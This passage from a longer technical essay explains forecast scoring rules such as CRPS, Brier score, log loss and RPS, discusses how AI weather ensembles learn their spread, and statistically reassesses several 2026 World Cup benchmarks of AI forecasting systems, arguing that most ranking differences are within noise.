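CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|.

Here *y* is the result, and *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the result. The second gives credit for stated spread. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the size of the error. The CRPS is measured in the units of the forecast, such as feet or goals, and a lower score is better.

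Suppose the true values follow a bell curve around the forecast mean, with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares forecasters who all state the correct mean but different spreads.

| Stated spread | Average CRPS | Results outside all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single number) | 7.98 | 100% |
| 5 | 6.10 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.64 | 4% |
| 20 | 6.56 | under 0.1% |

The forecast whose spread matches the actual uncertainty scores best. A spread of 5 makes the score 8% worse, and leaving out the spread makes it 41% worse. The forecaster with cancelling errors would average 6.14 on this scale, so his errors show up in the CRPS even though his histogram looks fine.

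The score can also distinguish between forecasts of a football game that give the same probability of winning. The Super Bowl section described two 65% favourites, one with an expected margin of 4 points and a volatility of 10.4, the other with an expected margin of 6 points and a volatility of 15.6. If the first description is true, a forecaster who gives it has an expected CRPS of 5.87 on the points margin, while a forecaster who gives the second has an expected CRPS of 6.24.

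### How AI ensembles learn their spread

Early AI weather models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. If a storm could take either of two tracks, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, a blurred storm that matches neither. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) made an ensemble from GraphCast by altering its starting states. The ensemble's spread was consistently too small, and it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the quantities they tested.

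Their own model, GenCast, learned from 40 years of reconstructed past weather. For each 12-hour step, it refines random noise over 20 rounds into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise leads to different forecasts, so repeated runs form an ensemble. In a test on the weather of 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. These combinations are far from independent, since all of them use the same year and neighbouring altitudes share most of their errors. GenCast's spread was usually close to its error, and its rank histograms tended to be flat.

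ECMWF trained a model directly on the CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The model makes a small number of forecasts from the same starting state, each with different random noise, and training adjusts the model to improve their joint score. The version ECMWF later put into service used two forecasts at a time in training.

With two forecasts, the CRPS corrected for their small number is zero if the truth lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer one. A model that always makes two identical forecasts is therefore scored on its full error every time, while one that scatters them too widely will often put both far from the truth on the same side. The average score is lowest when the forecasts scatter just as the truth does. ECMWF altered the formula slightly because the score is zero whenever one forecast is exactly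 right, however far off the other is.

This model, AIFS ENS, went into service on 1 July 2025 and produces 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared it with the physics ensemble over a year of forecasts. AIFS ENS was up to 25% better for upper-air conditions and also better for temperatures near the ground, but the physics ensemble was better for wind speed ten metres above the ground.

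For several upper-air variables, however, the spread of AIFS ENS was larger than its error, so it overstated its uncertainty. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it used altered starting states from the physics ensemble, which has larger errors and so needs more spread.

The CRPS barely penalizes this kind of fault. If outcomes scatter by 10 around the mean, stating a spread of 12 raises the average CRPS by only 0.9%, while reducing both the error and the spread by 10% lowers the average CRPS by 10%. An ensemble with more accurate forecasts can therefore easily get a better CRPS than a rival with a more reliable spread, so forecasters still need to check the spread separately.

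On 12 May 2026 ECMWF introduced a second version, with a new training score designed to work across several spatial scales. ECMWF had to replace the first version because the physics system that supplies the starting data changed that day. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new data raised the old version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. This was a regime change with a known date, like the loss of football crowds in 2020, but ECMWF could generate several months of data from the new regime in advance and train on them, which no football forecaster could do.

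Other AI ensembles now have nearly the right spread too. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives rank histograms for six weather variables. For forecasts ten days ahead, the two outer slots together held between 4.6% and 5.2% of the results, compared with the 4% expected. If the forecasts have no other fault, a share of 5.2% means the spread is about 6% too small.

A method that needs much less computing also comes close to AIFS ENS on CRPS. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) takes models that produce a single forecast and randomly changes their internal settings, without retraining them, to create an ensemble. AIFS ENS was best at every lead time from 6 hours to 15 days, but ten days ahead the best perturbed ensemble trailed it by only 0.036 on a scale where 0 means no better than past averages and 1 means perfect. The perturbed ensembles fell behind mainly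 on the reliability of their spread and on measures that score several quantities together.

### The limit for a single yes-or-no event

A temperature or a points margin can take many values, so each result gives some information about whether the spread was right. For a yes-or-no event, the CRPS is the Brier score, which does not depend on how firm the stated probability is.

One might hope to design a better score. Suppose a forecaster reports a whole curve *Q* over the unknown probability θ, and receives a score *S*(*Q*, 1) if the event happens and *S*(*Q*, 0) if it doesn't. If his own beliefs about θ have mean *m*, the score he expects is

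*m* · *S*(*Q*, 1) + (1 − *m*) · *S*(*Q*, 0).

A gambler's expected score depends on the mean of his beliefs but not their spread. A gambler with the brown box and a gambler with a green one both have *m* = 0.45 for the first coin, so they expect the same score from any report. If one of them expects to score higher by reporting the two-spiked green curve, so does the other. So no scoring rule can give both of them a reason to report what they believe.

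Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman drew attention to this problem in machine learning, where several methods train a program to report such a curve. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022), they showed that the training scores then in use do not reward honest curves. One approach averages an ordinary score over the reported curve. With the Brier score, that average is

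(*m* − *y*)² + Var(θ),

where *m* and Var(θ) are the mean and variance of the reported curve, and *y* is 1 or 0. Any reported doubt makes the score worse. Someone who honestly reports the green curve expects 0.45, while someone who says 0.45 with complete certainty expects 0.2475. Some methods add a bonus for wide curves to counteract this, but then the size of the bonus determines how much doubt the program reports. In a 2023 paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, the three extended their negative result from particular training scores to scoring rules in general.

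Observing more events doesn't help if each has its own θ. In a long series of new green boxes with one coin in each, 45% of the coins pay, the same as with brown boxes.

The CRPS has a similar limitation, even for temperatures and margins, because it doesn't separate luck from doubt about the mean. Suppose luck contributes a standard deviation of 6 to the result and doubt about the mean contributes 8. Together they give a standard deviation of 10, since 6² + 8² = 10². A forecaster who attributes all 10 to luck will get the same score as one who knows that most of the spread comes from his own ignorance, although the first should learn much less from the result.

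### Scoring pairs and groups

The way round the problem, as with the boxes at the outset, is to ask about two or more events that share the same θ. For two coins from one box, the chance that both pay is E[θ²], so

Var(θ) = P(both pay) − P(one pays)².

This is 0.405 − 0.45² = 0.2025 for a green box and zero for the brown box. A forecaster who states the chance of a double payout therefore also states his parameter uncertainty, and an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards him for getting it right.

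The next table gives the expected log losses of two forecasters, one who treats the box as brown and one who treats it as green. Each forecasts the complete result of one or two coins.

| What happens | Forecaster who assumes brown | Forecaster who assumes green |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, either box | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two coins, brown box | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| Two coins, green box | 1.38 | 0.99 |

When the pairs come from green boxes, the one who assumes green gains 0.39 per pair on average. After about eight pairs, the results would typically favour him by 20 to 1.

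Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues used this idea to train AI models in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). Their models predict two outcomes of the same situation and can use the first outcome when predicting the second. A model that can already determine θ gains nothing from the first outcome. One that can't should change its second prediction, just as a gambler who sees a green box pay should go from 0.45 to 0.90. The size of the change shows how uncertain the model was about θ. The researchers proved that a model makes the best possible use of the first outcome exactly when it has what they call second-order calibration, meaning that its stated variance matches the real variance of θ among the cases it can't tell apart. For one test they used photographs that several people had labelled, so each photograph supplied repeated outcomes.

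Pairs of outcomes reveal the mean and variance of θ but not the rest of its distribution. For example, a purple box might have a 46% chance of never paying, an 18% chance of paying half the time and a 36% chance of always paying. Its θ has the same mean and variance as the green box's, so no score based on pairs can tell them apart. Groups of three outcomes can, because the chance of three payouts in a row is 38.3% for the purple box and 36.5% for the green one. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues developed the general version in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024). Groups of *k* outcomes reveal the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ, so larger groups reveal more of the distribution.

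In sport, a season is a natural group of matches. In the Leicester calculation, two forecasters gave the imaginary club the same probabilities for every match, but their standard deviations for its points total were 7.8 and 12.7. The first forecaster allowed only for luck, while the second also allowed for doubt about the club's strength. If 12.7 is right, the second forecaster's CRPS for the season total averages 7.2 points and the first's averages 7.5, where lower is better. With log loss on the totals, about nine such clubs would typically be enough to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1, if the clubs' totals were independent.

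Weather forecasters use groups for a similar reason. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) notes that GenCast learns how conditions across the whole map vary together. The usual CRPS, however, scores each place separately. Suppose the output of each of two wind farms has a standard deviation of 10, and the two always rise and fall together. A forecaster who wrongly treats them as independent still gets the best possible average CRPS of 5.64 for each farm. But for their combined output, he gives a standard deviation of 14.1 instead of 20, and his average CRPS is 11.57 instead of the best possible 11.28.

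Grouping works only if the events share something. Two coins from one box have the same θ, but a club's matches in August and April may not, because its strength drifts. The variance estimated from pairs of matches reflects only the part of the club's strength that lasted from one match to the other. Matches closer together share more of that strength, but they may also share a temporary cause, such as an injured goalkeeper, which a forecaster could mistake for uncertainty about the club's lasting strength.

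## Ranking forecasters on the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup

Weather services can check their ensembles against new measurements every day, but football's World Cup takes place only every four years. The 2026 tournament in Canada, Mexico and the United States had 104 matches. Several research groups used it to test AI systems because the results could not have been in any model's training data. Five of them published rankings, with different systems in first place. A tournament of this size can reveal large differences between forecasters, but most differences in these rankings were small.

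### Four AI systems and a betting market

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) gave four AI systems the same prompt about 24 hours before each match. Each system searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a defeat, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money on one of the three outcomes.

The betting market was the fifth forecaster. Its probabilities came mostly from one bookmaker's opening odds, with the overround, which averaged 5%, removed. The AI systems could look up newer odds than these, so the market was a weaker benchmark than closing odds would have been.

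With three possible results, the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who gives each result a probability of one-third scores 0.667. The market's return is the return from betting $100 on every favourite.

| Forecaster | Correct results | Brier score | Log loss | Brier, group stage | Brier, knockouts | Betting return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 | 0.486 | 0.431 | +10.0% |
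| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.489 | 0.428 | −18.1% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.491 | 0.425 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.493 | 0.429 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.485 | 0.477 | +3.7% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that no agent beat the market's Brier score. That is true of the whole tournament, but Grok and Claude beat the market on log loss. They also write that the market led on Brier score within each stage, which is wrong by their own figures. Gemini had a better Brier score than the market in the group stage, and the other three agents did in the knockouts, where Gemini came last.

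### Adding the error bars

Ding and colleagues warn that the differences between agents have wide intervals but don't report them. The intervals for accuracy can be calculated. A forecaster who is right 68% of the time has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/104), or 4.6 percentage points, while accuracy across the whole field varies by three points, or three matches.

That standard error describes how much one forecaster's accuracy might change in another tournament. It overstates the noise in a comparison between forecasters, because they share most of their luck. All four agents picked the same result in 92% of matches, so an upset usually lowered all their scores. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by using only the differences between two forecasters on the same match. Gemini picked a different result from the other three in only six matches, and finished three correct results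 behind GPT-5.5 and Grok. Even if the others were right in three of those six matches and Gemini in none, the most lopsided split possible, chance would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time.

The same method works for Brier scores. The researchers released their forecasts and odds, so anyone can subtract the market's score from Claude's for each match. Over the first 94 matches, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.061. If the last ten matches were similar, the mean difference over 104 matches has a standard error of 0.006. Claude's mean score has a standard error of 0.037, six times as large.

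Claude's deficit of 0.0017 is therefore less than a third of a standard error, and a single match could have reversed it. The market gave a draw between Paraguay and Australia a 43.5% chance, Claude gave it 35%, and the match ended 0–0. If Paraguay had scored once and every other result had stayed the same, Claude would have finished 0.0014 ahead of the market. Another result helped Claude. It gave Australia a 30% chance of beating Türkiye, the market gave 19%, and Australia won. If Türkiye had won, Claude's deficit would have been 0.0063.

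### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists often compare forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let *d*_i be the difference between two forecasters' losses on event *i*, and let *d̄* be its mean over *n* events. The test statistic is

DM = *d̄* / √(*V*/*n*), with *V* = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ_k is the covariance between differences *k* events apart. If the two forecasters are equally good, DM roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance terms matter when forecasts overlap. For example, if someone predicts inflation a year ahead every month, one surprise affects twelve forecasts in a row. Football forecasts made the day before a match don't overlap, so the test can drop these terms and becomes an ordinary paired comparison. For Claude and the market, it gives 0.0017/0.006,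 or about 0.28. Two equally good forecasters would end up at least that far apart 78% of the time.

Matches can still be related in other ways. On the last day of a group, several teams may need only a draw, and a forecaster who misjudges how they will play will make the same error several times. An analyst can allow for this by bootstrapping the tournament's 34 match days instead of its 104 matches, as Brill and colleagues redrew whole football games instead of single plays. With about three matches a day, a correlation of 0.1 between differences on the same day would raise the standard error by about 10%.

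Resampling days doesn't account for every correlation between matches. If Claude rates Spain lower than the market does, it probably does so for all of Spain's matches, which are on different days.

### How many matches would be enough

Suppose the true difference between two forecasters is δ, and the match-by-match difference has standard deviation *s*. To have an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about

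*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) · *s*/δ)²

events. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *s* at 0.061 and δ at 0.0017, *n* is about 10,000 matches, or nearly a hundred World Cups. Turned around, the formula shows that one World Cup has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.017, ten times the gap between Claude and the market.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, made a similar calculation for yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They measure a forecaster's edge as the market's Brier score minus his own, and find that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts. (This edge is a difference in scores, not the expected profit per unit staked.)

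To derive a figure of that size, let *b* be the market's probability and *p* the forecaster's, and suppose *p* is correct. The expected difference in Brier score is (*p* − *b*)², and its standard deviation is 2|*p* − *b*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)). An edge of 0.02 means the forecaster disagrees with the market by 14 percentage points. When *p* is near 0.5, the standard deviation is also about 0.14, and the formula gives about 390 forecasts.

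Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that an edge of 0.01 would take about four times as many forecasts. This is right if the forecaster still disagrees with the market by 14 points but his disagreements are less well founded. If he disagrees by only 10 points and is always correct, the edge is also 0.01, but the differences in score vary less, so twice as many forecasts are enough. If his disagreements are on average half justified, so that the truth lies midway between his probability and the market's, he has no edge.

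### Returns are noisier than scores

The agents' betting returns range from −18.1% to +10.3%. Ding and colleagues treat this spread as a real difference in how well the agents make decisions, but much of it could be luck, as with the agents in KellyBench.

Betting $100 on the favourite in every match made a profit of $1,041 on $10,400 staked, a return of 10%. The returns on the individual bets imply a standard error of just under 8 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the overall return runs from about −5% to +25%. Seven-tenths of the profit came from the 32 knockout matches.

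Claude placed only 73 bets and often backed draws and outsiders, so its loss has a standard error of about 14 points. Its return is 1.3 standard errors below zero. Grok placed nearly all its bets on favourites, so its standard error should be close to 8 points. If the two returns were independent, the 28-point gap between them would have a standard error of about 16 points. The actual standard error is probably larger, because results that helped Grok often hurt Claude.

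According to the paper's abstract, betting against the market's favourite was unprofitable for all four agents, but its table shows a return of +33% for Grok, on only five such bets. The other three agents lost money this way in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied. Favourites with a market probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. Almost anyone who bets against favourites in such a tournament will lose, even with good reasons for the bets.

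### Five benchmarks and their winners

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with and without web search, with two kinds of prompt and at three times before each match. This produced 8,736 forecasts, but there were only 104 results to score them against.

Two other studies have almost identical names. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to make seven picks per match, including the result, the exact score and whether both teams would score. In *WorldCupArena*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) asked 13 systems for probabilities and for predicted line-ups, goalscorers, cards and match statistics.

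*AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) studies ten AI assistants that each made one forecast of the entire tournament, including the full knockout bracket, before it began.

| Study | First place | Ranked by | Uncertainty reported for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Betting market, then Claude Opus 4.8 | Brier score | None |
| Schröder and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Brier score | 95% intervals and paired tests |
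| Wang and colleagues, six models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Points for correct picks | Resampling of matches, paired intervals |
| Wang and colleagues, 13 systems | Claude Opus 4.7 | Weighted mix of many scores | None |
| Shianifar and Faiud | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Points for correct picks | None |

The two studies that reported uncertainty found no clear winner. In Schröder and colleagues' study, Gemini had a Brier score of 0.506, with a 95% interval from 0.433 to 0.587, and the last-placed model scored 0.546. None of the 21 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mistral came closest to significance, although the gap between Gemini and Mistral was larger. A smaller gap can be closer to significance when two models' forecasts are more alike, because the differences between their scores then vary less from match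 to match.

In the same study, pairing did show that web search improved the Brier score by 0.023, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.040, even though that improvement is much smaller than the uncertainty in any single model's score. In the 13-system study, by contrast, all three systems with a search version did better without it. The two results are compatible because the models without search in the 13-system study received a prepared package of news, statistics and odds, while those in LLM-SoccerArena received little more than the fixture.

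In the six-model study, Claude finished first with 897 points and GLM last with 813. Wang and colleagues redrew the 104 matches 10,000 times, and Claude came first on match points in only 54% of these redraws. Claude led GPT-5.5 by 22 match points, with an interval from −49 to +94. The researchers also added up the same picks in five ways, which produced three different winners. Claude fell to fifth of six when every match day counted equally.

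### Rankings that depend on a few events

The leaderboard exaggerates the differences between its 13 systems. The top and bottom systems have overall scores of 33.8 and 22.8, but Wang and colleagues passed the raw scores through an S-shaped curve before displaying them. Reversing the curve gives 46.6 and 43.9, a gap of less than three points. The best system picked 70.7% of results correctly, compared with 69.7% for a group of human fans and 68.3% for a bookmaker's favourites. Differences of one or two points mean very little over about a hundred matches, and the systems were not all scored on the same matches.

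In AI World Cup, the ranking depended almost entirely on the knockout bracket. Across the ten assistants, the standard deviation was 8.65 for group-match points and 88.65 for knockout points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the most group results correctly, 46 out of 72, but finished sixth overall. The other assistants got between 42 and 45, so the whole range is about one standard error. GPT-5.5 Thinking won by 27 points and was the only assistant to name Spain as champion, which alone was worth 20 points.

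Some of the knockout scores are hard to explain by poor forecasting alone. The published formula awards two points for each team correctly placed in the round of 32, and more for later rounds. Since 32 of the 48 teams reached that round, a bracket filled in at random should earn about 43 points for it and about 76 across all the knockout rounds. Five of the ten assistants scored less than 76, including two that scored zero. Either their brackets were missing or unreadable, or the program applied a stricter rule than the published formula, and either way the final ranking partly measures something other than football forecasting.

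The six-model study has a milder version of this problem. It reports that accuracy fell in the closest matches, from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals. The semi-final figure comes from six models' picks in only two matches, and the favourite lost both. Because the models mostly agreed, their twelve picks contain little more information than two.

### One market with two scores

Even the betting market's score differs between studies. Schröder and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.498 for closing odds over the 104 matches, while Ding and colleagues report 0.469 for their market using the same formula. This difference is 17 times the gap between the market's score and Claude's.

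Closing odds are newer and should be better, so the choice of odds is unlikely to explain why they scored worse. Extra time is a more likely cause. By their own account, both studies and the six-model study score the result after 90 minutes. The six-model study counts seven knockout matches that were level at that point, including the final. With seven draws and at least three upsets, favourites can have won no more than 22 of the 32 knockout matches, but Ding and colleagues credit the market with 23. They appear to have recorded draws only for the four matches that went to penalties, and to have counted matches won in extra time as ordinary wins.

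Three such matches would explain roughly half of the difference between the two market scores. Settling them as draws would also cut the profit from backing every favourite from 10% to about 5%, and could change the gap between Claude and the market by up to its full size.

A Brier score from one study therefore can't be compared with a Brier score from another, even for the same matches. Gemini's best result in LLM-SoccerArena was 0.497, which sounds much worse than Claude's 0.4705 in the other study. But it was level with the closing odds as scored in its own study, just as Claude was roughly level with the market in the other. (Gemini's 0.497 is also the best of seven models, so some of it is probably luck.)

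### Single picks and missing draws

A forecaster who has to name one result should rarely name a draw, because a draw is seldom the likeliest result even when its chance is 25%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless criticise their six models for predicting between 8 and 14 draws when 27 occurred. Probabilities from the same tournament show no bias against draws. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the four agents gave draws an average chance of about 23%, which amounts to roughly 24 draws over 104 matches. Luck alone gives the number of draws a standard deviation of about four, so 27 is unremarkable.

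The same objection applies to the finding that 28% of the models' exact-score picks were 2–1. If 2–1 is the most likely score in many matches, a forecaster trying to be right as often as possible should pick it in all of them. Asking forecasters for probabilities instead of a single score avoids this problem.

Some of the benchmarks also included a separate confidence rating. Shianifar and Faiud found that assistants with higher average confidence were no more accurate, but they compared only ten assistants. Schröder and colleagues compared forecasts from the same model and found that accuracy rose from 50% in the least confident group of forecasts to 73% in the most confident. A model may give higher confidence ratings when one team is much stronger, which its probabilities already reflect. Neither study tested whether the ratings add any information to the probabilities.

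### Which score suits football

Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton argued in 2012 that the usual scores ignore something important about football, namely that its three results have an order. A draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. They recommended the ranked probability score (RPS), which averages the Brier scores for two yes-or-no questions: whether the home team wins, and whether it avoids defeat. In symbols,

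RPS = ½[(*p*_H − *y*_H)² + (*p*_H + *p*_D − *y*_H − *y*_D)²],

where *p*_H and *p*_D are the forecast chances of a home win and a draw, and *y* is 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the others. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the CRPS applied to three ordered results.

Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to a home win, 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, while another gives 60%, 15% and 25%. If the home team wins, they get the same Brier score (0.245) and the same log loss (0.51). The first forecaster, who put more on the draw, gets a better (lower) ranked probability score (RPS), 0.091 compared with 0.111.

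Edward Wheatcroft disputed this reasoning in 2021. He argued that a score should help to identify the forecaster whose probabilities are closest to the truth, and that rewarding near misses does not help with this. In simulations where one forecaster was better than another, he could identify the better one more reliably with log loss than with the RPS or the Brier score.

All three are proper scoring rules, but they differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error. Suppose the true chances are 45% for a home win, 27% for a draw and 28% for an away win. The table shows how much two errors of ten percentage points add to the expected score.

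| Score | Ten points moved from home win to away win | Ten points moved to the draw, five from each side |
|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | 0.0200 | 0.0150 |
| Log loss | 0.0276 | 0.0230 |

The RPS penalises the error about team strength four times as heavily as the error about draws. With the other two scores, the ratio is 1.3 or less. The RPS weighting may be reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know which team is stronger. Log loss suits a bettor better, because he can lose as much on a mispriced draw as on a mispriced win, and because it corresponds to the growth of his bankroll. A study's organisers should choose the score before the tournament, because when forecasters are as close as these, someone who chooses it afterwards can often determine which forecaster ranks first.

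### What a forecast report should contain

A useful report needs little more than the usual leaderboard. It should give the forecaster's mean score with an interval, and the paired difference from a baseline such as the betting market, also with an interval. It should state how many independent events the scores rest on, which is not the same as the number of forecasts, and it should show the results by period. For Claude in the study by Ding and colleagues, using the published results, the report would look like this:

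| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.471 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Difference from the betting market (positive is worse) | +0.002 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.010 to +0.013 |
| Events | 104 matches on 34 days |
| Difference in the group stage | +0.003 (standard error 0.008) |
| Difference in the knockouts | −0.003 (standard error 0.007) |

The interval for the mean mostly reflects how predictable the matches were, so the interval for the difference is better for comparing forecasters. It rules out a large gap between Claude and this market in either direction, which is more informative than saying that Claude lost.

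Results by period can show whether a forecaster's advantage lasted, for example after a company updated its model during the tournament. In the six-model study, Claude led by 14 points in the first half and was three points behind the leader in the second. Each period has fewer matches than the full tournament, so it needs its own standard error. The change from a lead to a deficit between the group stage and the knockouts is well within what chance could produce.

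When the forecaster is an AI system, the report should also include the number of runs. Shianifar and Faiud ran each assistant once, and recommend several runs in future because the same assistant can produce a different bracket each time. As with KellyBench, extra runs would not add any matches, and all forecasts of the tournament winner would still be scored against a single result.
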